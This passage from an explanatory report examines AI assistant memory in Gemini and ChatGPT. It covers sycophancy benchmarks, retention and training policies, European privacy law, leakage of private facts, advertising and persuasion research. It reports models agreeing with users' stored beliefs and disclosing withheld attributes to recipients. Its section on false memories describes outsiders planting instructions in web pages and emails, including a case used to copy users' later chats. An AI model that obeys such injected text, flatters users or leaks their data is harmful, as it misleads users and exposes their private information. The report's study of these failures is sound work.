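OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones. GPT-5.2 had a lower sycophancy rate than GPT-4o on the same cases, and in Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini showed a significant change but GPT 5.1 did not. Google's models differed little from one another. Gemini 3 Pro failed 100% of the PersistBench sycophancy questions, and in smaller samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 100% and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98%. Scores this close to 100% could easily hide a modest improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most recent Google model with a result in these studies, but it is no longer Google's latest.

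### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a better instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several instructions on five models. One told the model to ignore memories unless it strictly needed them, which reduced the failures but also suppressed useful personalization. A more balanced version, written by an automated process that reviewed earlier failures, told the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as fact. It worked well on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro remained highly sycophantic.

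The researchers also tried using a second language model to choose which memories to pass on for each question. Average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because the memories that lead to sycophantic answers are often relevant. The designer's opinion of practical fabrics, for example, is about fabric, so it passes a relevance check. Gemini's context packing also selects material for each question, so it may do more to keep out irrelevant facts than to reduce sycophancy.

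A stricter filter reduced sycophancy. It used dense retrieval, the matching by meaning that Gemini also uses, and passed on only the memories that scored above a set level of similarity to the question. At the strictest setting, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14% and leakage disappeared, but the rate of failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. The exact 14% figure deserves little weight because it is lower than the roughly 30% found in a separate test with no memories at all.

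Users can make the same trade for a single question. Gemini's temporary chats don't use memory, so someone who wants to know whether they behaved badly in an argument can ask there and still get personalized recipes in their other chats. They would have to retype any relevant background, and they might still get an agreeable answer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one in 30% of cases without memory.

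## Privacy and manipulation

A temporary chat stays out of Gemini's memory, but Google still holds the text for 72 hours. During that time the company may use it to answer the user, process feedback and guard against abuse, sometimes with the help of human reviewers. Ordinary chats last much longer. In its privacy notice, Google gives these periods:

| Data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats saved while Keep activity is on | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
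| Temporary chats, and chats while Keep activity is off | 72 hours |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Instructions the user has saved | Until the user deletes them |
| Some usage data, such as how often someone uses Gemini | Until the user deletes the Google account |

Reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to those companies, but this protects the user less if the chat itself contains a name and an employer. If a user sends feedback from a temporary chat, Google can keep the conversation for up to three years.

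A fact can be hard to delete because it may exist in several records. Suppose a user asks Gemini to remember that she has diabetes, and over the next few months asks about insulin in other chats. If she deletes only the saved fact, Gemini can still infer her condition from the chats, and if she deletes only the chats, the saved fact remains. She could also remove "has diabetes" from the Memory summary, but the chats that support that conclusion would remain. Gemini may be less likely to draw the conclusion again after she removes it, since it kept a record that Ellis had changed something about her cats. To be confident that the information is gone, the user would have to delete the saved fact, the chats and the summary entry. Even then, she couldn't retrieve a copy that a reviewer had already read.

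Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have erased, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order didn't involve Google, but Google's notice allows it to keep some data longer for legal reasons.

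### What Google trains on

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 with a blog post and a technical paper, which describe the training data differently. In the post, Woodward wrote that Google trains on "limited info, like specific prompts in Gemini and the model's responses". In the paper, Venkatachary also listed the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help Gemini answer those prompts. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the word "like" introduces examples rather than a full list. But someone who read only the post would probably not guess that an excerpt from an email could become training data.

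The help page on connected apps is more explicit. Google states there that it does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library, but that when an email or file is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". If a user asks Gemini when an appointment is, and the clinic's confirmation email is only two lines long, the whole message could enter the training material. Human reviewers may see it too. Photos have more protection, since reviewers don't look at the pictures unless the user sends feedback or Google is dealing with abuse.

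Before training, Google tries to reduce the personal information in this material or applies methods such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. Woodward says Google doesn't train Gemini to learn a license plate number, only to find the number when its owner asks. The aim is sensible, but Google gives no figures in these documents for how often the filtering misses personal information.

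A user can stop Google from training on future chats by turning off Keep activity, but Personal Intelligence requires that setting to be on, according to a March 2026 Google help page. Someone who wants Gemini to find a hotel booking in Gmail therefore has to let Google save the exchange and possibly train on it. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can keep memory on while opting out of training.

### The dispute over the default

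When Google turned on learning from past chats by default in August 2025, the main objection was that users hadn't asked for it. PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* (2025) complained that users had to discover the feature and disable it themselves. It quoted Katherine Argent, a privacy advocate, who warned on X that Personal Context allowed Gemini to train on chats by default.

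Argent confuses two settings in her warning. The memory switch controls whether past chats influence later answers, while Keep activity controls training, so turning off memory doesn't stop training. The confusion is understandable, because Google introduced the memory switch in the same post where it announced that it would soon use a sample of uploaded files to improve its services.

Roth's *Google’s Gemini AI will get more personalized by remembering details automatically* reports a reply from Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal that users can turn the feature on and off at any time. This is true, but it does little for people who never open the settings page. Defaults can have large effects. In a 2001 study of a US company's retirement plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, against 49% of a comparable group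 who had to sign up. Staying in a savings plan is a different decision from sharing chats, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the direction probably does.

PPC Land also presented having memory on by default as a difference between Google and OpenAI, which is unfair to Google because ChatGPT's memory is also on by default in most countries.

### Why Europe waited

Google did not explain why its August 2025 launch left out Europe. PPC Land inferred that the reason was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which sets strict conditions for consent. This is plausible, but the later rollout complicates it. Memory reached the UK on 29 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026), and Germany that spring, as part of what heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*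 calls a limited version for the European Economic Area. It was on by default in both countries, so Google evidently concluded that European law allows this default.

The legal basis for Memory is still unclear because Google gives two in its privacy notice. It lists Memory among the features that rely on the user's consent, but also cites a "legitimate interest" in using past conversations to make answers more relevant. Under the GDPR, a company relying on legitimate interests doesn't need consent, though it must weigh its interests against the user's and let people object.

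If Google relies on consent, having Memory on by default is a problem. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance does not count as valid consent, and a switch that is already on looks very similar. Legitimate interests might be enough to justify remembering a user's taste in comic books, but normally not their health, religion or political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Google warns that Memory may use sensitive details from chats. An extra consent screen for European users would resolve much of this, but Google mentions none in its UK announcement.

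The nearest regulatory cases don't address what an assistant remembers. Ní Aodha's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Google's AI model* describes an Irish inquiry into whether Google should have carried out a data protection assessment before developing PaLM 2, an earlier language model. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, to order Google in July to give other companies' AI apps the same access to Android features that Gemini has.

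Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reports that Google left Europe out of the worldwide release of the connected apps "for now". Google also withheld Gemini Spark, an agent that runs errands such as booking travel, from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In September, TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) noted that Google had given no reason for withholding Spark, which is now called Tasks. Simons's *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (2026) reported on 3 December that Tasks was expanding to 184 more markets and that Google was still working on a European release.

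TNW's article highlighted the Digital Markets Act, but that law can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK. Privacy law fits the pattern better, since both countries have laws similar to the GDPR. Nigeria, which Google also left out when it expanded Spark in July, doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

### What memories contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), one of two studies of ChatGPT memories donated by users, analyzed 2,050 entries from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, so these users rarely chose what it remembered. Under the GDPR's definition, 28% of the entries contained personal data.

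The second study is larger and more reassuring. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 1,200 donated account exports and found 12,112 stored memories from 766 users. A language model labeled each memory for health information, financial details, credentials such as passwords, facts about third parties, and several other categories. Most memories were mundane, and a small fraction were sensitive. This is compatible with the first study's result, because the legal definition of personal data includes harmless facts such as a first name. Garimella argues that the sensitive memories still matter because ChatGPT reuses them in later chats.

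People who donate their data may have less to hide than people who don't, so both studies could understate how much sensitive material memories contain. The studies also cover only lists of short entries, whereas Gemini can draw on whole inboxes, including messages from friends who never consented. According to the help page on connected apps, Google also uses Photos to infer a user's relationships and past locations by linking the user's face to places and times.

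### When assistants reveal what they remember

A private fact need not be secret from everyone. A patient wants her doctor to know about her depression, and perhaps her sister, but not her landlord. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this idea contextual integrity, meaning that information should flow only as the setting in which someone shared it allows. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which the person shared it.

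Memory makes these rules harder to follow because facts from a conversation about a marriage and from a work email can end up in the same context window, often with nothing to mark where each came from. A misplaced fact is awkward when only the user reads it, as with ChatGPT's repeated references to Del Rosario's divorce, but it is more serious when the assistant is writing to someone else.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this second situation in *CIMemories*. They invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave language models these profiles along with tasks such as writing a message to a particular recipient. Each attribute was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For example, a health condition belongs in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that CIMemories measures whether a model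 discloses or withholds each attribute, while their own PersistBench measures whether memories distort an answer.

The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. GPT-5's violation rate was only 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. It leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt. An assistant that leaks little in a short trial could therefore still disclose a good deal over a year of use. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

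These profiles were unusually full. The ChatGPT users in Garimella's study had about 16 stored memories each, and those in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* about 26, so a typical saved list gives a model much less to leak. A Gemini account with Gmail connected may give it more. The benchmark is also more relevant now that assistants act for their users. During a task, Gemini may share a user's name, address or details the user finds sensitive with other services, and Google warns that it can share data with third parties unexpectedly. Venkatachary mentions, as a safeguard, that the model aims not to make assumptions about health and similar subjects unless the user raises them. This should reduce intrusive remarks to the user, but it doesn't directly address what Gemini tells other people.

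### False memories from outsiders

An outsider can also try to put information into memory. Assistants read web pages, emails and documents, and may treat text in them as an instruction from the user. If that text causes an assistant to store false information, the information can affect conversations long after the user has closed the page.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT in 2024 and in Gemini in February 2025. OpenAI at first treated his report as a safety issue, not a security flaw. After he showed that a planted memory could be used to copy a user's later conversations, OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app, but this didn't by itself prevent false memories. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, because an attacker would first have to trick the user and Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session.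 The second reason is weaker now, since Gemini's memory mainly held saved facts in early 2025, while today Gemini can search a user's mail and carry out tasks. Venkatachary reports that Google has since made Personal Intelligence more resistant to such attacks, but gives no success rates.

Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial gain. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that over 60 days they had found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count doesn't measure how many assistants stored the text or changed their recommendations, but the prompts show that the technique is being used outside laboratory demonstrations, by ordinary marketers as well as criminals.

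### Advertising

The companies that run the assistants have a simpler way to influence users, because they already hold the profiles. Google currently says that "Your Gemini Apps chats are not being used to show you ads" and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. This statement doesn't mention the summaries and insights that Gemini derives from chats, which the same notice lists as a separate kind of data.

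ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks policy changes, reports that Google revised its general privacy policy to permit personalized ads based on Gmail or Photos content if users opt in, which the policy previously ruled out. This summary is weak evidence for the exact terms, and the reported change applies to Google's services in general, not specifically to Gemini's memory.

OpenAI has gone further by testing ads in the assistant itself, starting in February 2026 with US adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. At launch, it said it would choose ads based on the conversation's topic, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and that users could turn this personalization off. It also promised that ads would be labeled, would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and would not give advertisers access to conversations. The promise about answers matters most, because an answer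 that quietly favored a sponsor would be much harder to notice and discount than a labeled ad. It would also be the hardest promise for outsiders to check.

### Whether a profile makes AI more persuasive

Concern about manipulation is based on the idea that knowing more about a person makes it easier to change their mind. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

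GPT-4 beat people significantly with personal data and not significantly without it, but this doesn't establish how much the data added, because the main comparison is between GPT-4 and people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports more direct evidence from experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point of persuasion on average. Training a model specifically to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence both had larger effects.

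Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their study was far larger and isolated the effect of personalization. But both studies used information collected for a single conversation, and neither tested what an assistant could do with two years of chats about someone's debts, marriage and fears.

A longer experiment suggests that time alone doesn't make an assistant very persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. One likely reason is that the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the hidden arguments appeared only when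 users raised it.

That comparison is between hidden and open persuasion, so it can't show what a memory profile would add. It is evidence against the idea that a provider could easily shift political views by slanting everyday answers. The 21-point figure suggests a different danger, which is that a company could have a large effect without a profile or concealment if it could get people to sit through the conversation.

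Shopping may be easier to influence than politics, because people often have no firm view about which of two similar products to buy. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook ads matched to people's personality traits led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ads. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw each ad, so people were not randomly assigned to ads. Even if the real effect is smaller, an advertiser can profit from a change of one or two percent across millions of people. Memory could also help with timing. For example, an assistant with a saved note that a user's lease ends in March could mention a moving company shortly before then.
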